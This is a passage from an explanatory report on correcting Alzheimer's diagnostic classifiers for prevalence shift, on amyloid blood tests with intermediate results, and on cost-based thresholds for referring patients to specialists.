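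At a clinic where 15% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients would include 150 with Alzheimer's and 850 without it. The pattern would appear in 60 of the 150 and 85 of the 850, so the right probability of Alzheimer's for the same scan is 60/145, or 41%.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p):

odds of disease given the scan = [ P(scan | disease) / P(scan | no disease) ] × odds of disease before the scan

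If people with the disease look the same in both places, and so do people without it, the ratio in square brackets does not change. Only the last factor differs, so

clinic odds = stated odds × (prevalence odds in the clinic / prevalence odds in training)

A stated probability of 80% means odds of 4. In the training sample the prevalence odds are 1, and in the clinic they are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.176 = 0.71, a probability of 0.71/1.71, or 41%.

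| Stated probability (half of training sample has the disease) | Corrected probability (15% of clinic has it) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

A clinic that wants to act only on a real probability of 80% would have to wait for a stated probability of about 96%.

With more than two diagnoses, the software multiplies each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its share in the clinic to its share in the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

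The training prevalence in the formula must be the one the classifier effectively learned. This can differ from the prevalence in the training data, because many programs give rare diagnoses extra weight during training. If a program gives two groups equal total weight, the prevalence to use is 50%, however many patients were in each group.

The clinic also has to know its own prevalence. If the true figure were 25% instead of 15%, the stated 80% should become 57%. Published figures are a poor substitute for a local count, since they can differ even when they describe the same source of patients. Lepcha and colleagues' OASIS-3 sample had fewer impaired people and milder Alzheimer's than their ADNI sample, but Hariharan and colleagues, who drew 300 people from OASIS-3, describe the cohort as having more established dementia than ADNI.

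*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a version of the correction that learns from local patients. It adds the same constant b to every patient's log odds:

corrected probability = σ( logit(p) + b )

The program sets b so that the average corrected probability equals the proportion of a local pilot group who turned out to have the condition. Like Young's correction, this requires waiting for the outcomes.

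### When the correction fails

*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of antibiotic resistance in four academic hospitals, states that the formula assumes only prevalence differs between sites, while the patients within each group look the same. This assumption often does not hold in memory clinics.

Suppose the clinic's Alzheimer's patients are at an earlier stage, so the pattern of atrophy appears in only 20% of them instead of 40%. It then appears in 30 people with the disease and 85 without it, so a patient with the pattern has a 26% probability of having Alzheimer's, but the formula still gives 41%. For patients without the pattern, the formula underestimates the risk, giving 11% when it is really 14%.

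If other conditions, such as hippocampal sclerosis, cause the same pattern in 15% of the clinic's patients without Alzheimer's instead of 10%, the correct probability for a patient with the pattern falls to 19%. Prevalence accounts for most of the error in the stated 80%, but the 41% obtained by correcting for it is still more than twice the correct probability.

Mixed disease is also a problem, because the formula requires each patient to be classed as either having the disease or not. A patient with both Alzheimer's and vascular damage may count as a case in one clinic but not in another, depending on which diagnosis the doctors record as the main one. The training label and the clinic's label then mean different things, and adjusting the prevalence odds can't correct for this difference.

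### Does calibration survive a new population?

Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) show in *AdaptAD* how calibration can worsen while discrimination holds up. They trained ten models on ADNI data to classify people as healthy or as having MCI or Alzheimer's. They fixed all the settings before testing the models once on 988 people from OASIS-3. The table shows four of the ten models, with the expected calibration error in the last two columns.

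| Model | AUC, ADNI | AUC, OASIS-3 | Error, ADNI | Error, OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptAD (network pretrained on photographs) | 0.745 | 0.780 | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| MedicalNet (network pretrained on medical scans) | 0.710 | 0.749 | 0.021 | 0.201 |
| 3-D network without pretraining | 0.616 | 0.753 | 0.106 | 0.342 |
| Logistic regression on brain measurements | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.054 | 0.109 |

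All ten models had a higher AUC in OASIS-3 than in ADNI, because the groups were easier to separate, but were less well calibrated. Good calibration in ADNI did not predict good calibration elsewhere. MedicalNet had the smallest calibration error in ADNI and one of the largest in OASIS-3.

Lepcha and colleagues attribute the problem to prevalence, since 48% of their ADNI sample had MCI or Alzheimer's, compared with 26% in OASIS-3. That is probably only part of the explanation. The predicted risk of impairment was too high throughout for the four models they plotted, with calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.27. When all the errors go in the same direction, the calibration error equals the gap between average predicted and observed risk, so the average prediction must have been about 50% or slightly more.

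Well-calibrated predictions would have averaged 48% in ADNI. OASIS-3 had a larger share of healthy people, which would have lowered the average prediction if only prevalence had changed, but the average did not fall. Either the healthy or the impaired people in OASIS-3 must therefore have received higher probabilities than similar people in ADNI. It was more likely the healthy people, because the Alzheimer's patients in OASIS-3 were milder. The prevalence formula would then leave the probabilities too high, but a constant fitted to local outcomes would correct the average whatever the cause.

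The milder disease caused errors of its own. AdaptAD recognised only 42% of the Alzheimer's patients in OASIS-3 and labelled another 38% as MCI.

Bondade's progression model shows another sign that more than prevalence can change. A change in prevalence should not affect the calibration slope, because it shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount. But the slope was 1.23 in cross-validation and 2.06 in later ADNI patients, while the AUC stayed at about 0.87. The model's probabilities for the later patients were much too close together, as well as too high on average. Only about 73 of those patients progressed, so the size of the change in slope is uncertain.

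Discrimination can also fail, and correcting the probabilities cannot fix that. Honey, van Maurik and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers*, developed a model for patients with MCI at an Amsterdam memory clinic. They measured its discrimination by concordance, which is like the AUC but also accounts for when patients progress. Concordance was 0.77 in French memory clinics, but 0.56 among Australian volunteers with MCI recruited from the general population, which is hardly better than guessing.

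Moving a model to the general population can distort the probabilities even more. *Dementia risk prediction in the general population* describes a test on 10,007 people whose average predicted risk was 6.3%. That implies about 630 cases of dementia, but only 36 occurred. Short follow-up may explain some of the gap, and 36 cases are too few to measure the gap well.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) presents a model that predicts decline from spinal fluid measurements. Its developers left each centre out of training in turn and found that the model's uncertainty estimates remained reliable at the centre left out. But all the centres belonged to one American consortium, and the developers leave tests on independent cohorts to future work. Outside dementia, *Validation and simplification of the MR PREDICTS @24H model for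 outcome prediction* reports that a model for stroke patients gave new patients an average predicted probability of independence of 42.4%, and 43.0% of them achieved it.

So calibration can survive a move, but a clinic can't assume that it will.

### How many local patients a re-check needs

A small local sample is enough to find a large error. If a classifier predicts an average risk of 45% and only 15% of 200 patients have the disease, chance can't explain the difference, because the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

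Correcting the probabilities takes more patients. Suppose the true prevalence is 15% and the clinic estimates it by counting diagnoses. The table gives 95% intervals for how much the corrected value of a stated 80% probability could vary by chance, assuming the formula's other conditions hold.

| Local patients with a diagnosis | Estimated prevalence | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% to 22% | 26% to 53% |
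| 400 | 12% to 19% | 34% to 48% |
| 1,000 | 13% to 17% | 37% to 45% |

Even the widest of these ranges is far below 80%, so a rough correction is much better than none.

Checking the whole range of probabilities takes more patients. The earlier rule of thumb was 100 people with the condition, or 200 for a calibration curve, and at least as many without it. At a prevalence of 15%, that means about 670 or 1,330 patients. A clinic that scans about 114 people a year, as Freiburg did, would need six years to reach the smaller number and almost twelve to reach the larger. Checking predictions of progression would take even longer, because Freiburg recruited for three years and had 12 patients who progressed and had usable follow-up. At that rate, reaching 100 would take 25 years.

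*Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence* describes a liver cancer model with an AUC of 0.98 in 62 new patients. Its calibration slope was 2.7, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 46. The probabilities were clearly too close together, but 62 patients were too few to estimate by how much.

Sample-size calculations for a particular model, like the one Riley's group did for covid-19, normally require researchers to assume how well the model will perform at the new site, which is what they are trying to find out. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that accounts for this uncertainty.

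Few clinics could collect enough patients on their own, so clinics with similar scanners and referral patterns would have to pool their results. They would also need to check any correction on separate patients, which *ARMD-Predict* acknowledges it did not do.

A clinic without a specialist gets its reference diagnoses from the specialists to whom it refers patients. If it refers only the cases where the classifier is uncertain, it will never learn how often the classifier's confident answers are wrong. To find out, it also has to refer a random sample of the confident cases.

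## Blood tests with an intermediate result in primary care

Few clinics without a specialist could collect enough outcomes to recalibrate a scan classifier, but blood tests may soon give these clinics a simpler option. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first blood test for the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease, and by September 2026 it had cleared four. Three of the four sort patients into three groups instead of two. This in effect builds in deferral, because patients in the middle group usually need another test. But the tests detect amyloid, and a patient with amyloid in the brain may have memory problems for a different reason.

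### What the tests measure

Small amounts of the proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease also circulate in the blood. One is Aβ42, a form of beta-amyloid whose blood level tends to fall as plaques form in the brain. Laboratories often divide that level by the level of Aβ40, a more common form, to allow for differences in how much amyloid people produce. The other is tau with a phosphate group attached at position 217 or 181, written p-tau217 and p-tau181. According to the manufacturer's brochure, Roche's *Elecsys Phospho-Tau (217P) Plasma* (2026), p-tau217 rises at about the time PET scans can first detect amyloid, well before they can detect tau tangles. It is therefore mainly a marker of amyloid, despite its name.

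Lumipulse, the first Alzheimer's blood test the FDA cleared, divides p-tau217 by Aβ42. A patient with 0.15 picograms of p-tau217 and 25 picograms of Aβ42 per millilitre has a ratio of 0.0060. Amyloid plaques raise p-tau217 and lower Aβ42, which both increase the ratio.

PrecivityAD2, from the company C2N Diagnostics, turns its measurements into an "Amyloid Probability Score". It combines the ratio of Aβ42 to Aβ40 with the ratio of p-tau217 to tau that has no phosphate at that position. C2N's formula is proprietary, but the usual way to do this is a logistic regression:

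P(amyloid) = σ( a + b × tau ratio + c × amyloid ratio )

Here σ is the sigmoid, and a, b and c are fitted to data from patients who have also had a PET scan or spinal fluid test. Like a scan classifier's probability, the score may be miscalibrated, and it depends on how common amyloid was among the patients used to fit it.

### From one cut-off to two

Blood marker levels overlap between people with and without amyloid, so any single cut-off is a compromise between missed cases and false positives. Roche set a low cut-off for Elecsys pTau181, a test meant to rule out amyloid in primary care. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for this test describes a study of 312 primary care patients who also had an amyloid PET scan. The blood test was positive for 38 of the 41 patients with amyloid, but also for 132 of the 271 without it. Negative results were therefore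 correct for 139 of 142 patients (98%), but positive results for only 38 of 170 (22%).

The test was less useful for older patients. It was negative in 59% of those aged 55 to 70 but only 28% of those aged 71 to 80. The study included nobody over 80, an age group in which dementia is common.

Patients close to a single cut-off can also switch between positive and negative by chance. One blood sample had an average p-tau181 level 9% below the cut-off, yet 8 of 90 repeat measurements across three batches of reagent were positive.

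With two cut-offs, the laboratory can put the lower one where few patients with amyloid fall below it and the upper one where few patients without amyloid rise above it. Patients in between get an intermediate result. For Lumipulse, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives these rules:

| Ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42 | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00370 or less | Negative | Look for other causes |
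| 0.00371 to 0.00737 | Indeterminate | Consider further testing |
| 0.00738 or more | Positive | Interpret with other clinical information |

The patient with a ratio of 0.0060 is in the intermediate group. The cutoff for a positive result is twice the cutoff for a negative one, so a small measurement error will rarely change a negative result to a positive one or the reverse.

Moving the cut-offs closer together makes the intermediate group smaller but puts more doubtful patients in the positive and negative groups, so a smaller intermediate group is not necessarily better. Meglio (2026), in *FDA Clears Roche's Single-Biomarker Elecsys pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease*, reports that the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics achieved an indeterminate rate of 10% with a panel of several markers, compared with the 15% to 20% that an industry initiative considers typical. Without the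 error rates in the positive and negative groups, a doctor can't tell whether the panel is better than a test with a typical indeterminate rate.

Fixed cut-offs also stop working if the measurements drift. In December 2025 Lumipulse's manufacturer, Fujirebio, told laboratories to stop using certain batches that could put too many patients in the indeterminate and positive groups. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lumipulse G pTau217/BAmyloid 142 Plasma Ratio* (2026) lists the cause as still under investigation. Faulty reagents affect a blood test much as a new scanner affects a scan classifier. A laboratory can notice such a shift simply by tracking the share of patients in each group.

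### The four tests cleared in the United States

The FDA cleared its first four blood tests for Alzheimer's in little more than a year, according to the Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). All four are for people who already have symptoms or complaints of cognitive decline.

| Test | Cleared | Minimum age | Setting | Intermediate results |
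|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumipulse | May 2025 | 50 or 55 | Specialised care | Under 20% |
| Elecsys pTau181 | October 2025 | 55 | Before referral to a specialist | None (one cut-off) |
| PrecivityAD2 | August 2026 | 40 | Alongside a clinical assessment | 17.3% |
| Elecsys pTau217 | August 2026 | 55 | Primary and specialist care | About 20% |

Both ages for Lumipulse come from the regulator, which gives 50 in its decision summary and 55 in its press release. The figure of about 20% for Elecsys pTau217 is calculated from the percentages in Roche's brochure, as explained under the next heading.

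Only the two Elecsys tests are clearly meant for general practice. PrecivityAD2 is for professionals "experienced in evaluating cognitive impairment", according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026). These could include some GPs, but a clinic without a specialist may have nobody who qualifies.

Lumipulse and PrecivityAD2 were accurate for patients whose results were not intermediate. In the Lumipulse study of 499 people, the FDA reports that 91.7% of those with a positive result had amyloid and 97.3% of those with a negative result did not. For PrecivityAD2, tested on 1,142 people, the figures were 97.6% for positive results and 93.1% for negative ones, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Clears PrecivityAD2 Alzheimer Blood Test for Symptomatic Patients 40 and Older* (2026). C2N calls its intermediate result "likely positive", and 77.3% of the patients who received it had amyloid.

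### The same positive result in a general practice and a memory clinic

Roche tested Elecsys pTau217 on 238 patients in primary care and 720 in specialist care, using the same cut-offs for both and amyloid PET as the reference. Its brochure gives only percentages, but most of the primary care counts can be calculated exactly from them. Because of rounding, the primary care numbers of intermediate and negative results are uncertain by about five patients either way. The specialist care counts are certain to within a few patients.

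| Result | Primary care | With amyloid | Specialist care | With amyloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 46 | 36 (78%) | 275 | 248 (90%) |
| Intermediate | about 49 | 13 (24% to 30%) | 143 | 60 (42%) |
| Negative | about 143 | 2 (1%) | 302 | 19 (6%) |
| All | 238 | 51 (21%) | 720 | 327 (45%) |

The brochure's sensitivity of 96.1% in primary care is 49 out of 51 patients with amyloid, including 13 who had an intermediate result. Including them is reasonable if all 13 go on to have another test. But only 36 of the 51 (71%) had a positive result, so a GP who treated "intermediate" as "negative" would miss 15 patients with amyloid instead of 2.

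A positive result meant a 90% chance of amyloid in specialist care but 78% in primary care, mostly because amyloid was less common there. The prevalence correction from the previous section predicts the drop well. A 90% chance is odds of 9.2. The prevalence odds were 0.27 in primary care and 0.83 in specialist care, so

9.2 × 0.27 / 0.83 = 3.0

which is a probability of 75%. The observed 78% comes from only 46 patients and has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the two agree. For this blood test the correction works, at least between these two groups of patients.

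Amyloid prevalence also varies between general practices. In the pTau181 study, only 13% of the primary care patients had amyloid. At that prevalence, a positive Elecsys pTau217 result would mean a 67% chance of amyloid. A negative result becomes more reliable as prevalence falls, so these tests are better at ruling out amyloid in general practice than at confirming it.

A label such as "likely positive" can mislead for the same reason. If half of the patients in the PrecivityAD2 study had amyloid, the 77% chance of amyloid in its middle group would correspond to 48% in a practice with Roche's primary care prevalence. A patient labelled "likely positive" there would be slightly more likely not to have amyloid than to have it.

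### Swedish physicians before and after the blood result

A Swedish study shows what doctors do with intermediate results. Sebastian Palmqvist, a neurologist at Lund University, presented its interim findings at a conference in London on 14 July 2026. The Alzheimer's Association's press release, *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026), has the more detailed conference abstract attached.

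The study included 165 physicians and 1,310 patients with MCI or dementia, 383 in primary care and 927 in specialist care. Each patient had a PrecivityAD2 blood test with two cut-offs. The physicians recorded a diagnosis and a plan for each patient in a questionnaire, then filled it in again after receiving the test result. Dementia specialists independently assessed the primary care patients, so their assessments could be compared directly with those of the primary care physicians.

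The reference diagnosis was a consensus among dementia experts, based on a clinical assessment and either a spinal fluid test or an amyloid PET scan. The experts did not know the blood results.

| Patients | Diagnosis by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Primary care physicians | 65% | 93% |
| Primary care | Dementia specialists | 76% | 94% |
| Specialist care | Dementia specialists | 74% | 89% |

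Before the blood result, the specialists were more accurate than the primary care physicians on the same patients (p = 0.003). Afterwards, the difference was no longer detectable (p = 0.83). The primary care physicians changed their diagnosis for 30% of patients and their accuracy rose by 28 percentage points, so at most one or two patients in every 100 can have gone from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

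The study had no control group of physicians who reconsidered their patients without a blood result. A second look might have helped a little, but it seems unlikely to account for much of the 28-point gain.

The reference standard matters more because the experts' diagnosis relied partly on a direct test for amyloid, whose result the blood test predicts. A physician who simply followed the blood result would therefore score well. The study is good evidence that primary care physicians can use the blood test to find out who has amyloid, but weaker evidence that they can tell whose symptoms amyloid explains. The abstract also doesn't report accuracy separately for patients with intermediate results, whom the blood test probably helps least.

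The test made primary care physicians' diagnoses about as accurate as those of specialists. After a negative result, the share of patients for whom primary care physicians were ready to make an immediate diagnosis rose from 12.9% to 25.0%. After a positive result, this share did not rise, whereas among specialists it rose from 1.9% to 55.4%. Palmqvist says the primary care physicians preferred to send patients with positive results to a specialist for confirmation, and he considers this appropriate.

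### The argument that scan classifiers are no longer needed

For staff who have no specialist at hand, the case for blood tests over scan classifiers is strong. An MRI classifier identifies Alzheimer's disease by atrophy, which has many causes. In Freiburg, an SVM identified Alzheimer's patients with an AUC of only 0.76. A p-tau217 test measures something much closer to the disease process, and Roche's study included ordinary primary care patients with other illnesses. Researchers have hardly tested scan classifiers on such patients.

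The output is also easier for a GP to use, because each of the three possible results has a known error rate and a recommended next step. The GP doesn't have to interpret a percentage or worry about whether a neural network was overconfident. A practice needs only a blood sample and a laboratory. Meglio reports that US laboratories already have more than 4,500 of the machines that run Elecsys pTau217, and that one run takes about 18 minutes.

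Lecanemab and donanemab are only for patients with confirmed amyloid, and an MRI classifier's probability of Alzheimer's does not confirm it. Patients being considered for either drug would still need an amyloid test, even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

### Amyloid that does not explain the symptoms

The main objection to the blood test is that it can indicate amyloid plaques but can't show whether they are causing the patient's symptoms. The FDA's decision summary for Lumipulse states that a positive result "does not establish a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease". Amyloid builds up for many years before symptoms, so an older person can have plaques and also have memory problems caused by depression, a medicine or another brain disease.

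Such patients may be common, because about a third of the healthy participants in Young's study had a high amyloid load. Suppose 100 older patients have memory problems caused entirely by depression, and 33 of them also have amyloid. At the error rates found in Roche's primary care patients, the Alzheimer's blood test would be positive in about 23 of those 33 and about 4 of the other 67. Of these 27 positive results, 23 would be correct about amyloid but would not explain the symptoms. The true number may be lower, because p-tau217 levels could be lower in people whose amyloid has not yet caused harm.

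Research on people without symptoms supports the same conclusion. Alzheimer Europe's *Results presented at AAIC 2026 show that a blood test may help* describes a study in which people with p-tau217 just above average had a 15% risk of cognitive impairment within five years and 45% within ten. If one of them had developed memory problems from a thyroid disorder in the first five years, the blood result could have led a doctor to attribute them to Alzheimer's.

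A negative result also leaves the cause of the patient's symptoms uncertain. Alzheimer's is unlikely, but the patient may have Lewy body disease, frontotemporal dementia or something treatable. Palmqvist notes that such patients may still need a referral.

The error rates also may not hold for unusual patients. Kidney disease, for example, can distort some of these blood measurements. C2N found consistent performance in patients with chronic kidney disease, but only one of the 958 participants in Roche's study had severely reduced kidney function. Such a patient's result could fall well outside the intermediate band and still be unreliable.

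A scan classifier solves few of these problems. It too was usually trained to recognise Alzheimer's, and hippocampal sclerosis or mixed disease can mislead it. MRI can still reveal a tumour, a stroke or a build-up of fluid, but that doesn't require an Alzheimer's classifier. There is a stronger case for continuing to use classifiers that predict progression, because Roche has not established that its tests can predict dementia. Korolev's classifier did predict progression, though mostly from cognitive and functional tests rather than the scan.

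### Who resolves the intermediate results

In Roche's primary care group, about 21% of patients had an intermediate result. A scan classifier would probably help little in these cases, even though many patients will have an MRI scan anyway. A primary care patient with an intermediate result has roughly a 27% chance of having amyloid. In the previous section's example, a pattern of atrophy appeared in 40% of people with Alzheimer's and 10% of people without it. Even if the pattern were equally informative about amyloid, and its errors were unrelated to those of the blood test, the doctor would still not know whether the patient had amyloid. Finding the pattern would raise the chance only to about 60%, and not finding it would lower the chance to about 20%.

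A PET scan or spinal fluid test can usually show whether amyloid is present, but some doubt remains. In the pTau181 study, three experts read each PET scan independently and split two to one on 13 of the 41 scans classed as positive. Both tests are also hard to get outside specialist centres, so a patient with an intermediate result goes back into the queue that the blood test was meant to shorten.

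Patients with a positive result join the same queue to see a specialist. Roche's *Clinical Use of the Elecsys pTau181 Plasma Test*, a guide for primary care, advises referring them for confirmation and a final diagnosis. A positive result on Elecsys pTau217 is far more reliable, but someone still has to decide whether amyloid explains the symptoms and whether the patient should have treatment. If 1,000 patients like those in Roche's primary care group took that test, about 190 would have a positive result and roughly 200 an intermediate one. A practice that referred both groups would send about 400 patients to a specialist, plus any with a negative result whose symptoms remained unexplained.

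## Choosing which patients to refer

A practice that refers 400 of every 1,000 patients after a blood test may be sending too many or too few, depending on the harm a referral prevents and what it costs. With a calibrated probability, staff can compare the two for each patient.

### Three costs and two thresholds

Suppose the staff can diagnose Alzheimer's on the spot, rule it out, or refer the patient. Let M be the cost of a missed case, F the cost of a false diagnosis and R the cost of a referral. These costs include harm as well as money. A missed case may lose the chance of treatment, a false diagnosis may leave the real cause untreated, and a referral takes travel, waiting and a specialist's time. Assume for now that the specialist is always right and that a correct decision on the spot costs nothing. For a patient with probability p of having the disease, the expected costs are:

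| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Rule out | p × M |
| Diagnose | (1 − p) × F |
| Refer | R |

Referral is the cheapest choice when R is smaller than both of the other costs, which gives

refer if R/M < p < 1 − R/F

The rule has two origins. In engineering, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. If either kind of error counts as 1 and a rejection counts as c, the system should answer "yes" when the probability is above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and reject everything in between. Korolev's limits of 30% and 70% would be right for a clinic where a referral is 30% as bad as either error. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the version for errors that are not equally bad, with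 the two thresholds above.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease to determine when a doctor should order a test before treating. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only between the two. Here, referral takes the place of the test.

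### A rural clinic

In an invented example, a rural clinic assigns a penalty of 10 to a missed case, 5 to a false diagnosis and 1 to a referral. Under the rule, it refers patients whose probability of Alzheimer's is between 1/10 = 10% and 1 − 1/5 = 80%.

| Probability of Alzheimer's | Rule out | Diagnose | Refer | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 4.75 | 1 | Rule out |
| 30% | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | Refer |
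| 60% | 6 | 2 | 1 | Refer |
| 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | Diagnose |

A missed case does twice as much harm as a false diagnosis, so the clinic needs to be 90% sure before it rules the disease out but only 80% sure before it diagnoses it. The range is therefore not centred on 50%.

Now suppose that the nearest specialist is a day's journey away and has a long waiting list, so a referral costs 3. The thresholds become 30% and 40%, and very few patients fall between them. The patient with a probability of 60% now gets a diagnosis on the spot, although it has a 40% chance of being wrong. Hu's formula for the highest referral cost that can ever be worthwhile is

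R < M × F / (M + F)

which is 50/15, or about 3.3, for this clinic. Above that, the staff should diagnose everyone with a probability over one third and rule the disease out for everyone else.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, since doubling all three leaves the thresholds unchanged. The staff therefore only need to decide how many referrals they would accept to prevent one missed case, and how many to prevent one false diagnosis. If they can't agree, they could start from the number of referrals instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that sets limits on rejection rates and finds thresholds that meet them. The staff then don't have to agree on the costs, though any pair of thresholds still implies a judgement about them.

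A missed case also matters less if the clinic will see the patient again in six months, and more if the patient will soon be too ill for lecanemab or donanemab.

### A specialist who can be wrong

Specialists make mistakes too. If a specialist has sensitivity s and specificity t, the expected cost of a referral is

R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − t)F

The second term is the cost of the cases the specialist misses and the third is the cost of the specialist's false diagnoses. Comparing this with the other two decisions gives new thresholds:

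lower threshold = (R + (1 − t)F) / (sM + (1 − t)F)

upper threshold = (tF − R) / (tF + (1 − s)M)

If s and t are both 100%, these reduce to the earlier ones.

*On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* provides some realistic values from a comparison of 1,920 people's clinical diagnoses with their autopsy results. Its published figures count patients who had both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease as not having Alzheimer's, which suits a study of subtypes but not this question. If we count them as Alzheimer's patients, we get the figures in the last two rows below, which also show the thresholds for the rural clinic's original costs.

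| Specialist | Sensitivity | Specificity | Refer between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 10% and 80% |
| Hypothetical good specialist | 90% | 90% | 16% and 64% |
| Autopsy study, mild dementia | 88% | 59% | 28% and 48% |
| Autopsy study, very mild impairment | 61% | 69% | no patients |

In the last row the lower threshold is just above the upper one, so referral is not quite worthwhile. That result is probably too pessimistic. Some people may have developed the disease between the visit and their death, and a doctor who hesitates to name a cause at such an early stage may not have ruled out Alzheimer's. A specialist who orders a PET scan or a spinal fluid test may also do much better. Estimates also differ between studies. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, which compared diagnoses from German hospitals with 455 autopsies, found a specificity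 of at least 89.5% for every disease it examined, including Alzheimer's.

The formulas also assume that the specialist's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. According to *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia*, doctors had recognised Lewy body dementia in only 41% of 1,020 people whose autopsies showed Lewy bodies in the cortex. They had diagnosed 80% of the others with Alzheimer's, and some of those patients probably had both diseases. A classifier trained on diagnoses like these will learn the same mistake, and the specialist who sees a referred patient may confirm it.

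A specialist's opinion may add little by itself to predicting progression. Klöppel and colleagues found that the Freiburg clinicians predicted it with an AUC of only 0.81. The benefit of a referral would therefore depend mostly on the further tests it made possible.

One simplification, by contrast, probably makes the referral ranges in the table somewhat too narrow. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds treat a test as having one fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests return a number, and a doctor can require a more extreme result before diagnosing a patient who seemed unlikely to have the disease. Ignoring this flexibility makes testing look less useful than it is, and a specialist who knows the classifier's probability can adjust in the same way. Blood tests already use some of the information in the number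 by reporting an intermediate result, which 12% to 17% of patients received in *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*.

### What miscalibration costs

In the earlier example, the specialist is always right and the costs are 10, 5 and 1. A patient who receives a probability of 85% is above the upper threshold, so the staff diagnose Alzheimer's on the spot. If the true risk is 65%, the expected cost is 0.35 × 5 = 1.75, while a referral would have cost 1. For 100 such patients, the clinic makes 35 false diagnoses at a total cost of 175, compared with 100 for referring them all.

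| Stated probability | True risk | Decision | Expected cost | Best decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 65% | Diagnose | 1.75 | Refer | 1 |
| 75% | 90% | Refer | 1 | Diagnose | 0.5 |
| 5% | 20% | Rule out | 2 | Refer | 1 |
| 95% | 85% | Diagnose | 0.75 | Diagnose | 0.75 |

The error in the last row does no harm because both numbers are above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the general point that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold a probability lies. This clinic should therefore look at the reliability diagram near 10% and 80%.

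Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities worsen the trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. If a clinic knows how its probabilities are distorted, it can adjust the thresholds without changing the software. In the earlier prevalence example, half of the training sample had Alzheimer's but only 15% of the clinic's patients did. That clinic should refer patients with stated probabilities between 39% and 96%, which correspond to true risks of 10% and 80%. If it kept the original thresholds of 10% and 80%, it would diagnose people whose true risk was as low as 41% and refer people whose true risk was as low as 2%.

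### Withheld answers in intensive care

Deferral can also disappoint in practice. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested neural networks that recognise 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from hospital records, chest X-rays or both. They withheld the answers with the highest entropy, measured the AUC among the remaining patients, and summarised the results over a range of cut-offs. If deferral removes the hardest cases, one might expect this AUC to be higher than the AUC for everyone. For most of the networks it was lower:

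| Network | AUC, everyone | AUC with answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse, trained with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Lechuga López and colleagues blame the problem on miscalibration, mainly in predictions for conditions that few patients have. MedFuse's calibration error averaged 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients who had the condition in question. The larger the error among those patients, the less withholding answers helped for that condition.

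The second measure is misleading, however. Suppose 8% of patients have a condition, and a program gives every patient an 8% probability of having it. The program is perfectly calibrated. But for the group of patients who have the condition, the measure compares the predicted 8% with the actual rate of 100% and gives an error of 92 points. Rare conditions will score badly on this measure even if their probabilities are right.

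A perfectly calibrated classifier can also have a lower AUC after deferral. Suppose it divides 1,000 patients as follows:

| Probability | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 60 |
| 4% | 400 | 16 |
| 1% | 400 | 4 |

The AUC is 0.83. If the program withholds its answer for the first group, the AUC among the other 800 patients is only 0.65, because the group that was easiest to rank above the rest is gone. But the program's labels, which are all "no", are wrong for 2.5% of these patients, compared with 8% before deferral. The drop in AUC therefore doesn't show that deferral harmed anyone. The last row of the networks' results also suggests that miscalibration isn't the main cause, since the extra weight on rare conditions improved the AUC after deferral even though the overall calibration error rose from 2 to 5 points.

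The study is still a good reason to check each diagnosis separately, because an average over 25 conditions can hide a bad result for one of them. A memory clinic would face the same problem with frontotemporal dementia, which few of its patients have.

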